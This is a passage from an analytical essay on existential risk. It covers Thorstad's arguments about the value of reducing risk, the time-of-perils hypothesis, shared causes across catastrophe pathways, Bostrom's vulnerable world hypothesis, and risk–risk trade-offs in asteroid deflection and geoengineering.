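The risk r cancels out. A higher risk leaves more to remove but also shortens the expected future that removing it would save, and in this model the two effects balance exactly. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Eliminating it entirely would be worth only one century.

These are relative reductions, which remove a fraction of whatever risk exists. An absolute reduction removes a fixed number of percentage points, and its value is the size of the reduction multiplied by v/r. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth a twentieth of a century if the risk is 20% in every century, but half a century if it is 2%. The more pessimistic we are about existential risk, the less value we should place on a given absolute reduction. The fairer comparison depends on what a given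 effort can achieve. Going from 20% to 10% is probably harder than going from 2% to 1%, but removing a single percentage point may be easier when the risk is 20% than when it is 2%.

Closing one pathway reduces risk by an absolute amount. If the pathway contributes b to the century's risk, closing it for that century alone is worth b × v/r, or its share of the total risk multiplied by the value of one century. Keeping it closed is worth much more. In a comment on Harris's summary, titotal calculated that if a new AI permanently halved a risk of 20% per century, the value of the future would rise from 4v to 9v. If the risk returned to 20% after one century, the value would rise only to 4.5v.

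Even if future centuries are more valuable than this one, high ongoing risk makes it less valuable to reduce this century's risk. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad models a century's value as growing with the square of its distance from the present. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5v if the risk is 20% per century, but 49,950v if it is 0.2%, where v is the value of this century. Faster growth puts more of the total value in the distant future, which people are unlikely to reach if risk stays high.

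Thorstad also applies the argument to a published estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to lower the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed a population of ten billion people for the next million years. On one of their three models of the danger, each year of life saved would cost $18 to $50. With an overall existential risk of 20% per century, Thorstad raises this to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending lowers the biological risk in this century only, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000, compared with his benchmark of about $100 for the best global health charities. But if the overall risk is just 1% per century and the reduction is permanent, the original estimate hardly changes, so the disagreement is mostly about how dangerous the rest of the future is.

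### The time of perils

The usual reply is that the risk will not stay at 20%. The time of perils hypothesis, often credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that humanity is in a dangerous period because its technology has advanced faster than its ability to manage it, and that if humanity survives this period, risk will fall to a low level and stay there.

Thorstad extends the model to cover this case. Let the peril last for N centuries with a risk of r in each, and let V_safe be the value of the future once it is over. Apart from a small term worth less than fv, a relative reduction of f in this century's risk is worth

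f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe.

The first two factors are the extra chance of surviving this century, and the next is the chance of surviving the rest of the peril. With a risk of 20% per century during the peril, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth the following number of present-day centuries:

| Risk per century afterwards | Peril of 2 centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
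| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Reducing existential risk now is very valuable only if the period of high risk is short and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do almost anything to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die within the year whatever she does, and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

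The formula also shows that a higher estimate of risk can strengthen the case for reducing it after all. A given relative reduction is worth most when r is about 1/N. Its value therefore rises with the risk up to about 50% per century if the peril lasts two centuries, but only up to about 2% if it lasts fifty centuries.

For super-risk, the hard part is keeping later risk low, because later risk is the total across all pathways. A single pathway left open at 1% per century would keep humanity in the top row of the table even if people closed all the others. On Ord's estimates, closing all the human-caused pathways would still leave a risk of about 0.02% per century from natural pandemics, asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars.

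Thorstad doubts that the peril will end so neatly. He points out that pessimists think risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and that future technology will be even more powerful. He considers three reasons to expect risk to fall anyway.

One argument for expecting risk to fall is that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague to assess, so he tests particular virtues that Ord hopes humanity will acquire, such as unity. A united world would care about everyone's survival rather than one nation's, but many countries contain at least 5% of the world's people. Uniting them could therefore make survival at most about twenty times as important to whoever was in charge, whereas a fall in risk from 20% to 0.01% would be a two-thousandfold change.

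Another reason to expect risk to fall eventually comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Risk would rise at first and then fall, as some economists think pollution does. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but in the model consumption drives the risk, whereas most pessimists blame technology. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources optimally between consumption and safety. In reality, each country would prefer to let others pay for global safety.

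Settling other planets would probably protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes, but by Ord's estimates these make up a tiny part of the risk. Thorstad doubts that a machine capable of taking over the Earth would be unable to overcome a few colonists on Mars. Settling other star systems might offer real protection because of the distances between them, but only after many millennia.

Thorstad leaves one further argument to a footnote because, he says, it would need far more space. The argument is that advanced AI might end the peril by managing all the other risks. Larks, commenting on Harris's summary, objected that this is the main reason most believers in the hypothesis accept it. Titotal at first defended the omission, because one paper cannot settle every question about AI, but came to agree that the argument deserved more than a footnote. The objection is strong, because Thorstad's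 doubts about wisdom, economics and space settlement could all be right without making the AI version any less likely.

In the same discussion, Wei Dai questioned the alternative, asking what could cause a 10% risk in every century for the rest of time. He argued that a civilisation that had developed nearly all the technology it could would face no more surprises and could build defences against every danger it knew about. A permanently high risk would require a threat that nobody could defend against or afford to defend against, and he put the chance that one exists at perhaps 20%. His argument shifts some of the burden of proof to those who expect risk to stay high for ever. It is less convincing about timing, because it leaves open how many dangerous centuries would come before such a civilisation, and the table shows how much that number matters.

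### Must the safe future be likely?

Three years after Thorstad's 2022 paper, Mathers (2025) asked in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* whether anyone had properly answered Thorstad. Several people had tried, mostly by arguing that a small chance of a safe future is enough.

*Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, *Ethics*, 2024) criticizes, among other things, a calculation by Bostrom. If humanity could live on Earth for another billion years with a population of one billion, there would be about 10¹⁶ future people. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. Thorstad replies that this reduction is much larger than it sounds. To have even a millionth of a percent chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need an average risk below about two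 in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than many pessimists think it is now. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, the expected number of future people would be about four billion.

In a reply to Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord agreed that lasting a billion years requires an extremely low average risk, but denied that the measure Bostrom was valuing would have to produce it. The measure only has to help humanity survive now, as long as there is some chance, perhaps one in a million, that risk later falls that far for other reasons. Ord noted that nautiluses, a type of shelled sea animal, have survived for about 500 million years, so risks of that order do occur in nature. The example shows that natural hazards can be very small, but it is weak evidence about the dangers a species creates for itself, which make up nearly all of the risk in Ord's own estimates.

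He made a similar point about biosecurity. If humanity has a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus, that possibility alone gives it an expected future of 1.25 million years, more than Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed. He called the assumption that risk would stay high the more contentious one. Another commenter asked why, and suspected that this was the main point of disagreement.

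A reader of Thorstad's blog series *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* quantified the reply by supposing that humanity faces a 10% risk in each of the next ten centuries and a one-in-a-million risk per century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a hundred-millionth of its size would then be worth 1.4 million lives by the reader's calculation, or about 390,000 by Thorstad's formula with Bostrom's population figure. Using the lower number, someone who gives this scenario only a 5% chance of being right would still value the reduction at about 19,000 lives.

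The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes the general argument that even a 1% chance of very high stakes makes the stakes high on average. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on Thorstad's blog Reflective Altruism, quotes this as an example of the "nontrivial probability gambit". Avoiding Chappell's conclusion would require showing that a safe future is vanishingly unlikely, which is much harder than showing that nobody has proved it likely. Suppose there is a 99% chance that risk stays at 20% per century forever, and a 1% chance that it drops to one in a million per century after two centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 0.1 centuries in the first case and 16,000 in the second, so the probability-weighted average is about 160 centuries.

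Chappell's arithmetic is correct, and it shows that super-risk in the long run does not make closing a pathway pointless. In the example, almost all the value of acting comes from the less than 1% chance that humanity ever reaches safety. It is a separate question whether people should let such a small probability decide what they do. Ord suggested that this would make a better criticism than Thorstad's, since the estimates may be about right as averages, but perhaps nobody should base decisions on averages that depend so heavily on unlikely outcomes. People alive today have less need to settle this question, because a catastrophe in their lifetimes would be terrible for them however long the future might have been.

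### Low risk has to stay low

Existential security, Ord's name for a lasting condition of low risk, requires more than reducing the total risk once. Any constant risk above zero makes catastrophe certain eventually. At a constant 0.1% per century, for example, humanity would have a 63% chance of perishing within 1,000 centuries and a 99.995% chance within 10,000.

Humanity has a real chance of surviving indefinitely only if the risk per century keeps falling, and falls fast enough. If the risk is 10% this century and halves every century afterwards, the total risk over all future time is about 19%. A slower decline may not be enough. If the risk in each century were 10% divided by the number of that century, it would fall to 5% in the second century, 3.3% in the third and 2.5% in the fourth, but the chance of surviving would still shrink towards zero.

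Ord has proposed holding each generation to a shrinking share of a finite "existential risk budget". He has praised Thorstad's discussion of how hard this cooperation would be. Each generation bears only a small part of the harm of extinction, and it has little power to punish later generations that take more than their share. One reckless generation can also use far more than its share of the budget. If the target is an average risk of one in a million per generation and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average back to the target.

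The total risk across all pathways also has to keep falling. People could halve the danger from every known pathway each century and still face catastrophe from one they had overlooked. If that pathway stayed at 0.1% per century, it would eventually account for nearly all of the remaining risk, and humanity could expect to survive for no more than about 1,000 centuries.

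## How shared causes keep the total high

Even if people knew about every pathway, closing them one at a time could lower total risk much less than they hoped, because the pathways may be linked. A single condition, such as hostility between great powers, can make several pathways dangerous at once. When people close one pathway, whoever was using it may also turn to another.

### One cause behind several pathways

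Suppose there is a 20% chance that some shared cause arises this century. If it does, it opens five pathways, each with an independent 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. If it doesn't, all five are harmless. Humanity would get past all five open pathways with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so

total risk = 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 19.4%.

Closing one pathway lowers the total only to 18.8%, because if the shared cause arises, there is still a 94% chance that at least one of the other four is fatal. Halving the probability of the shared cause lowers the total to 9.7%. Even closing four of the five pathways would lower it only to 10%, the risk from the remaining pathway.

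An analyst who studied each of the five pathways separately would find that each had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and might assume that they were independent. The table shows how badly that assumption would mislead her.

| Pathways open | Total with a shared cause | Total if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 19.4% | 41.0% |
| Four | 18.8% | 34.4% |
| Three | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 15.0% | 19.0% |
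| One | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

She would put the total at more than twice its true value and expect the first closure to lower it by 6.6 percentage points, when the actual reduction would be 0.6. As with Ord's overlapping risks, the total is lower than it would be if the risks were independent, but the early closures barely reduce it.

Closing the first few pathways lowers the total so little only because each one is so likely to end in catastrophe once the shared cause arises. If each open pathway had a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe instead of 50%, the total would be 4.5%, and closing one would lower it to 3.7%. That is a reduction of nearly a fifth, about what one would expect from closing one pathway in five. Halving the probability of the shared cause would still halve the total.

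The model also assumes that the pathways are harmless without the shared cause. If each had a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe even without it, the total risk would start at 27.1%. Halving the shared cause would lower the total to 18.3%, a fall of about a third instead of a half. That is still much better than closing one pathway, which would lower it to 25.0%.

### When danger moves to another route

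Closing a pathway can also shift danger instead of removing it. A terrorist group that can no longer obtain dangerous DNA might look for nuclear material, and a government that gives up one weapon might spend the money on another. Suppose that the possible catastrophes are mutually exclusive, so that their probabilities simply add. If the closed pathway had probability p, and a share s of that probability moves to other pathways, the total falls by

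p − sp = p(1 − s).

Closing a pathway with a 10% chance of catastrophe lowers the total risk by 10 points if none of its danger moves to other pathways, by 4 points if 60% moves, and not at all if all of it moves. These figures assume the pathways are mutually exclusive. If they are independent, the reduction is p(1 − s) multiplied by the chance of surviving everything else, where p is the pathway's probability and s is the share of its danger that moves.

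The share s measures the probability of catastrophe, not the number of people who switch. If half of a group of attackers turn to another weapon, and each is a fifth as likely to succeed with it, s is only 10%. Attackers presumably start with the route they think most promising, so their second choice will often work less well. Diversion also requires someone who can choose, so s should be close to zero for asteroids and laboratory accidents.

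### Great-power conflict as a risk factor

Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for a condition that raises total risk, much as doctors call smoking a risk factor for many diseases. His main example is war between great powers. Such a war could leave most of humanity alive and still make several other catastrophes more likely, for instance if governments rushed to build new weapons or stopped cooperating against pandemics.

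To measure a factor, Ord compares the total risk at the factor's present level with the total risk at the lowest level people could achieve:

contribution = P(X | f = present level) − P(X | f = lowest level),

where X is an existential catastrophe and f might be the probability of a great-power war. He guesses that if the great powers were certain not to fight one another, about a tenth of the existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear. With his total of one in six, that is about 1.7 percentage points, or 17 times the risk that he attributes to nuclear war. It would be double counting to add these points to his table as a new row, because the AI disasters and pandemics that a war would bring about already appear in their own rows.

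By Ord's guess, great-power war, the best-known shared cause, raises the total risk much less than the shared cause in the five-pathway model does. If the chance of such a war were 25%, his figures would imply a total risk of about 22% with a war and 15% without one. On his estimates, guaranteeing peace would remove a tenth of the total risk, whereas closing the AI pathway would remove about half.

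The comparison should also count only what the war itself would change. A world in which great powers had stopped fighting would probably also have wiser governments, and some of its lower risk would be due to those governments.

### The vulnerable world

The most dangerous shared cause might be the way the world is organised. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a drawn ball back.

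Nuclear weapons were a grey ball, because building one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are both very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a history in which building one took only glass, metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep this secret. But he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and some of them would have worked it out anyway. Before long, people would have been destroying cities for money, for revenge or out of curiosity.

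Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He gives this condition three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what almost everyone opposes. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when national security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely: many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

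He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | Why devastation becomes likely | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Home-made nuclear bombs |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to use a destructive capability | A weapon that gives a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first |
| 2b | Very many actors each have an incentive to do a little harm | A profitable process that ruins the environment worldwide |
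| 0 | A technology carries a danger that nobody has noticed | A physics experiment that goes catastrophically wrong |

Each black ball opens its own pathway, but the semi-anarchic condition makes many of them deadly. Governments could let only a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA. That would partly protect against some black balls in biology, but not against a new first-strike weapon. Bostrom thinks general protection would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance, and that protection against type 1 might require real-time surveillance of everyone. Even that might not prevent a type-0 disaster, since a world government could also overlook a hidden danger.

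The hypothesis doesn't imply super-risk, because the devastation it describes can fall short of an existential catastrophe. It counts any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. Humanity could recover from many such events. Bostrom mentions a stricter version about existential catastrophes, but he leaves even the weaker one open, saying only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen has since applied the hypothesis to artificial superintelligence.

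### Inventions that protect against other inventions

The danger of a technology depends partly on what else people have invented, unlike the colour of a ball in an urn, which is fixed. A cheap method of making deadly viruses might be a black ball in a world without vaccines, but a grey one in a world with fast vaccine factories and ultraviolet lamps in every building. Technological progress might therefore remove vulnerabilities faster than it creates them, and halting it could leave humanity with a dangerous invention and no defence.

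Bostrom accepts part of this objection. He considers a vulnerability closed once people can affordably prevent a technology from doing unacceptable damage, although he suspects that no such protection may be possible against nuclear weapons. The hypothesis is about a set of capabilities, which can include defensive ones. The objection therefore gives a reason to think that the hypothesis might be false, but doesn't show that it is confused.

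The total risk from a new technology depends heavily on how long the defence takes to arrive. If the technology carries a 1% annual risk of catastrophe until people can defend against it, a delay of ten years exposes them to a total risk of 9.6%, and a delay of fifty years to 39%. If the defence arrives before the danger, they avoid this exposure, so the order in which technologies arrive matters as well as how harmful or beneficial each one is.

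Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that people need not draw from the urn blindly. He considers the urn a crude model and proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, so that researchers can find black balls and avoid drawing them. He notes that a good mechanic can repair a car without knowing every one of its tens of thousands of parts. But a mechanic has seen many broken cars, whereas nobody has seen a civilisation destroyed by a future technology. Publishing such a map could also recreate Szilard's problem by showing would-be attackers where to look.

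Ćirković's point that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed set of people is more relevant to shared causes. He thinks totalitarianism enlarges it by radicalising people, including its victims. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If Ćirković is right, reducing totalitarianism would leave fewer people willing to use a black ball of any kind. The fictional example makes this process believable, but it isn't evidence of how many real attackers the process would produce.

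### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Black balls are new sources of danger, but people could also make the world safer by becoming harder to hurt. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas use an equation from the study of ordinary disasters:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

A hazard is an outside source of harm, a vulnerability is a weakness in human systems, and exposure is the contact between the two. A major earthquake threatens a city only if the city lies in an earthquake zone and its buildings or institutions cannot withstand the earthquake.

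Liu, Lauta and Maas divide both vulnerability and exposure into four kinds. For vulnerability, these are:

- ontological, which comes with being human, such as the need for food and air
- passive, which results from a failure to act, such as the lack of a defence against asteroids
- active, which people create through negligence, such as centralised electricity grids that a solar storm could disable
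- intentional, which people maintain on purpose, such as keeping nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning that could be false.

A vulnerability can act as a shared cause. Humanity depends on a few staple crops, for example, and an engineered crop disease, a volcanic winter or a nuclear winter could each ruin the harvests. Suppose the chances of this over a century are 10%, 5% and 1% respectively, and one such failure in five would lead to permanent collapse. The total risk is then about 3.2%. If new food sources halved the chance that a failed harvest led to collapse, the total would also halve, to 1.6%. Eliminating only the crop disease would lower the total more, from 3.2% to 1.2%, because it accounts for most of the risk. But new food sources would also help against unforeseen threats to harvests.

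Even a modest hazard can cause a catastrophe if people are vulnerable enough. Liu, Lauta and Maas point to past civilisations where small shocks set off a collapse, and argue that something similar could now end in existential catastrophe. They warn that policymakers might close off particular pathways and then stop, leaving the world in an overall state of "super-risk". They use the term in almost exactly the sense meant here, though it never became established.

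They add that blocking one path might have little or no effect on whether humanity reaches the same outcome by another. Their equation allows for this, but they don't estimate any of its three terms, so it doesn't show that the effect is that small. The historical evidence is also limited, because past collapses were regional and people elsewhere carried on. They reply that formerly separate civilisations have merged into one, which might leave no unaffected region from which to recover.

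### Features of the global system

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) argues that almost every global catastrophic risk, which it defines as roughly a risk of losing at least 10% of the world's population, depends on one worldwide system of economic, political and cultural relations. Many hazards, including nuclear weapons and advanced AI, arise within that system, and the system also affects how much damage a hazard does. For example, when a single container ship blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, it cost billions of dollars in lost trade.

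They think three trends have made the system more vulnerable. Its parts have become more interconnected, it has lost diversity, and people have come to rely on technology so complex that nobody fully understands it. They illustrate the first trend with a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Similarly, trade can make up for a bad harvest in one country, but a failure in a major exporter can spread to everyone who buys from it. Small disasters can therefore become less frequent for a long time while the risk of a very large one grows.

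Latent risks are harmless until something else goes wrong. For example, people have already used up most of the fossil fuels that were easy to reach. This matters little while industry is running, but it might prevent survivors from rebuilding industry after a collapse. That would make existential catastrophe more likely after any global collapse, whatever its cause.

To explain why the system keeps producing hazards, Arnscheidt and colleagues consider both the actors responsible and the incentives they face. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, 78 fossil-fuel producers account for more than 70% of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, and a handful of companies lead the race to build advanced AI. Restraining a few unusually reckless actors would remove most of the danger if they are the problem, but if the problem is profit and military rivalry, others would take their place, and the share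 s in the diversion model could be close to 1.

The framework shows where to look for shared causes, but it contains no probabilities, and Arnscheidt and colleagues say it is not a complete causal model. It also leaves largely unexplained how a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity would lead to the loss of humanity's future. Tightly connected supply chains clearly make some disasters worse, but it is much less clear how often they would make one permanent.

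### Many attackers with the same weapon

John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, quantifies a shared cause in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*. He distinguishes the mind that directs an attack from the tools it uses. He notes that Stalin could not have killed a million people in two years if he had been in Switzerland without the Soviet security apparatus. Of these tools, biotechnology worries Sotos most because so many people are gaining access to it.

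Suppose that N people are each able to end civilisation and that each has the same probability P of doing so in any year, independently of the rest. The median survival time of civilisation is then

ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P)), or roughly 0.693 / (N × P) years.

If 3,000 biologists each have a one-in-a-million annual chance of causing a catastrophe, the median time until one occurs is 231 years. With 30,000 biologists it is 23 years, and with 180,000 it is less than four. Adding one more attacker shortens the median by 28 days when there are 3,000, but by less than seven hours when there are 30,000, because the reduction is inversely proportional to the square of the number of attackers. If a superintelligence were only as dangerous as one biologist, preventing it would therefore gain humanity very little time.

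Removing a whole class of attackers also barely lowers the total risk, but only when that total is already close to 100%. Suppose the biologists are split equally among academics, company researchers, government scientists and amateurs. With 180,000 biologists, the risk over 20 years is about 97%, and removing all the amateurs lowers it only to 93%. If there are just 3,000, removing the amateurs cuts the risk by nearly a quarter, from 5.8% to 4.4%.

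The argument also depends on the assumption that every attacker is equally dangerous. Sotos counts a more dangerous attacker as several ordinary ones, so a superintelligence with a 5% annual chance of ending civilisation equals 50,000 biologists. He thinks biotechnology will reach that many people before such a machine appears. But by his own formula, adding the machine to his 3,000 biologists would cut median survival from 231 years to about 13. Another of his examples has 2,755 people and families rich enough to pay for a plague. If one of them had a 15% annual chance of causing it, the median would fall from 251 years to 4.2, and stopping that one attacker would reduce the risk far more than stopping all the others.

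Independence is the hardest assumption to defend, because every attacker's success depends on whether a microbe that could end civilisation is possible. Sotos says that nobody can reject the possibility, but that is far from showing that such a microbe can certainly exist. If there is only a 50% chance that it can, the 20-year risk from 180,000 biologists is about 49% instead of 97%. A superintelligence with other weapons could then add as much as 51 percentage points instead of three, so the argument that it is unimportant because it can add so little no longer holds.

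The figures are guesses. About 180,000 people wrote at least five scientific papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, but writing papers doesn't prove that someone could design, produce and release a plague. Sotos chose one in a million as an illustration, though he considers it probably too low. If both numbers had been right since the end of 2015, civilisation would have had only about a 14% chance of lasting until now. Survival is weak evidence against these numbers, since nobody would be left to record an extinction, but in such a dangerous world we would also expect to have seen some serious failed attempts.

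Finally, the formula holds P constant, but better defences could lower it for everyone. Halving P would double median survival. Sotos expects defences to lag behind attacks, because a microbe can spread before people produce a countermeasure and defenders have to prepare for any method an attacker might choose. This is a serious reason to doubt that protective inventions will arrive in time, but it applies less to measures such as DNA screening, which can stop an attack before anyone releases a microbe.

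His emphasis on tools is still useful, but it has a limitation. Taking away a weapon protects people from everyone who might have used it, but those attackers are free to find another. Stopping an attacker keeps him from using any weapon at all, though other people could still use the ones he might have chosen.

### Evidence for a shared cause

Several risks can be high at the same time without sharing a cause. One sign of a shared cause is that dangers coincide more often than their separate probabilities predict. In the five-pathway model, any given pair of pathways has a 5% chance of both ending in catastrophe, compared with 1% if they were independent. If the suspected cause explains the excess, the excess should disappear when researchers compare only cases in which that cause was equally strong.

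Researchers can't count existential catastrophes, so they would have to study lesser events, such as nuclear false alarms, laboratory leaks and AI companies skipping safety tests. If great-power rivalry is a shared cause, some of these events should become more common together after the rivalry intensifies, but asteroid near misses should not. If reports of asteroid near misses also increased, the more likely explanation would be that people had started paying more attention to danger.

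Even a clear correlation might be a coincidence, since many things have grown together over the past century. A very broad shared cause, such as scientific progress for nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI, predicts very little. Civilization Emerging's claim about the generators of nearly all catastrophic risks has the same problem. Testing it would require knowing which risks should fall when a particular generator weakens, by roughly how much, and which should stay the same.

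A change that affected the suspected cause without directly affecting the pathways would be better evidence. Suppose that two rival powers settle a border dispute unrelated to weapons or technology. If they then take missiles off alert, cut secret research on pathogens and relax the deadlines for military AI, the rivalry was probably driving all three. Records of why officials made these decisions would strengthen the case. But there have been few such episodes between great powers, so researchers would be much less certain than they could be after a medical trial.

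Forecasters could also estimate each risk twice, with and without a great-power war. Large differences between the two estimates across many pathways would show that forecasters believe war is a shared cause, but they could all be relying on the same mistaken theory.

A shared cause can keep other pathways dangerous after one is closed, but it gives no reason to expect the closure to make them more dangerous. If the closure diverts people to other pathways, activity on those pathways should increase soon afterward and among the same people. For example, investigators could follow a terrorist group that has abandoned work on pathogens and see whether it starts looking for nuclear material or gives up.

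## How closing one pathway can raise another risk

Danger can also grow elsewhere because of the protective measure itself, whatever would-be attackers do next. The rule for judging such a measure is

net reduction in total risk = risk removed − risk added.

Suppose a measure closes a pathway that had probability p of causing an existential catastrophe but opens a new one with probability q, and humanity has probability S of surviving everything else. If the pathways are independent, total risk falls by (p − q) × S. Replacing a 3% risk with a 1% risk therefore lowers the total by 2 percentage points if nothing else threatens humanity, and by 1 point if humanity has a 50% chance of surviving the other dangers. The other dangers can shrink the benefit, but the measure raises total risk only if q is larger than p.

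Reducing one risk can increase another, which people who study regulation call a risk–risk trade-off. *Risk versus Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995) collects case studies, including bans on dangerous chemicals that led to even riskier substitutes. The risk a measure is meant to reduce is called the target risk, and the risk it adds is called the countervailing risk. Airbags, for example, saved adults in car crashes but killed some children and small adults. Regulators can count the deaths on both sides, which is impossible for existential catastrophes. Analysts can still work out how large the added risk would have to be to cancel the benefit, and then ask whether it is likely to be that large.

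### Asteroid deflection

A technology that can push an asteroid away from the Earth might also push one towards it. Carl Sagan compared the problem to the story of Camarina, a Greek city in Sicily. As Skeptic magazine retells it, the citizens drained a marsh to improve public health, and their enemies could then destroy the city because the marsh no longer protected it.

Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, put the chance of a civilisation-disrupting impact in the next century at about one in 5,000. They also described how the means of preventing an impact could be used to cause one. Astronomers would need to find most of the roughly 2,000 asteroids at least a kilometre wide that cross the Earth's orbit. Engineers would learn to steer them with a series of nuclear explosions, since a single large one might break an asteroid apart. Someone with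 access to the catalogue and the rockets could then steer an asteroid into the Earth that would otherwise have missed. Of the 100 or so large ones known in 1994, only about one per century would pass close enough to be used this way. With nearly all 2,000 in the catalogue, an attacker might have to wait only a few years.

If deflection removed the whole natural risk, a one in 5,000 chance of a deliberate impact per century, or about one in 500,000 a year, would cancel the benefit. Sagan and Ostro thought misuse was probably much more likely than a natural impact, though they gave no figure. They pointed out that in 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of things the German people would need to survive, so one can't assume leaders will always avoid ruining their own countries.

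Sagan and Ostro recommended looking for asteroids immediately but developing deflection technology only after finding one on a collision course. The warning would probably come decades ahead, so waiting would add almost no risk. Building the technology early would protect only against objects that arrive before people could otherwise build a defence. Comets from the outer solar system may give just a few months' warning, but Sagan and Ostro thought that defending against those was beyond civilisation's means.

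Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues that the danger of misusing asteroid deflection is overstated. An attacker has to hit one small planet, while defenders can push the asteroid almost anywhere else. The asteroid would take months to arrive, which would give defenders with similar technology time to push it off course. A contagious pathogen would be a much cheaper way to kill most of humanity. The threat might grow if people settled the solar system, because a colony on Mars could attack Earth without suffering the consequences. Even then, a civilisation able to move large asteroids at will would probably have better weapons.

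These are good reasons to think misuse is very unlikely, but the natural risk is also very small. In *The Precipice*, Ord calls a self-inflicted impact extremely unlikely but says it may still be a bigger risk than a natural one. Astronomers have now tracked the vast majority of dangerous asteroids, which leaves even less natural risk for deflection to remove. Deflection technology could therefore add more risk than it removes, but on Ord's estimates both amounts are too small to matter much to the total.

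### Interrupted geoengineering

*Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) examines how stopping a geoengineering programme could cause rapid warming, even without an attacker. Governments could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, perhaps for only a few billion dollars a year. But the particles fall out within about five years, while carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If the spraying stopped, simulations suggest temperatures would rise by about 2 °C per decade, ten times the rate of warming when the paper appeared, until they reached the level they would have had without the programme.

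Anyone who could continue spraying would have a strong reason to, so Baum and colleagues consider a pandemic or nuclear war that destroys the ability to continue. If many countries could take over the spraying, the catastrophe would have to be enormous, since even the Second World War left the United States and others with plenty of industry. The survivors would depend on local farming, with dwindling supplies of fuel and fertiliser. As temperatures rose rapidly, they might not know what to plant, and the scientists who could have told them might be dead. Humanity might survive either disaster alone but not both. Baum and colleagues call this sketch exploratory, but they cannot rule out extinction.

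They assume that the programme carries almost no existential risk while it is running, and that it will hardly ever stop without some other disaster. Their formula then comes down to

net reduction ≈ c − d,

where c is the probability that ordinary climate change would permanently destroy advanced civilisation, and d is the probability that another disaster would do so only because sudden warming followed it.

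Ord's estimate for climate change puts c at 0.1% over a century. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a survivable disaster that stops the programme, and that the warming that follows makes one in twenty such disasters permanent. Then d is 0.25%, and geoengineering adds two and a half times as much risk as it removes. If the chance of such a disaster is only 1%, d is 0.05%, and geoengineering halves the risk.

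Geoengineering makes pandemics and nuclear wars more dangerous, so it adds less risk if those are prevented. Because the added risk depends on the other pathways, the simple formula with p and q doesn't apply. Someone who studied climate change in isolation would see the benefit of geoengineering but miss this added risk.

How often such a programme would stop is uncertain. The economic model in *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) assumes a 0.5% chance of stopping each year, or 39% over a century. But this covers stoppages from any cause, and the model assumes that nobody ever restarts the programme. Parker and Irvine are more optimistic in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (2018). They conclude that if a few powerful countries ran the programme together and kept spare equipment, it could withstand all but the most extreme catastrophes. They add that no single country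 could end the programme if several were able to maintain it.

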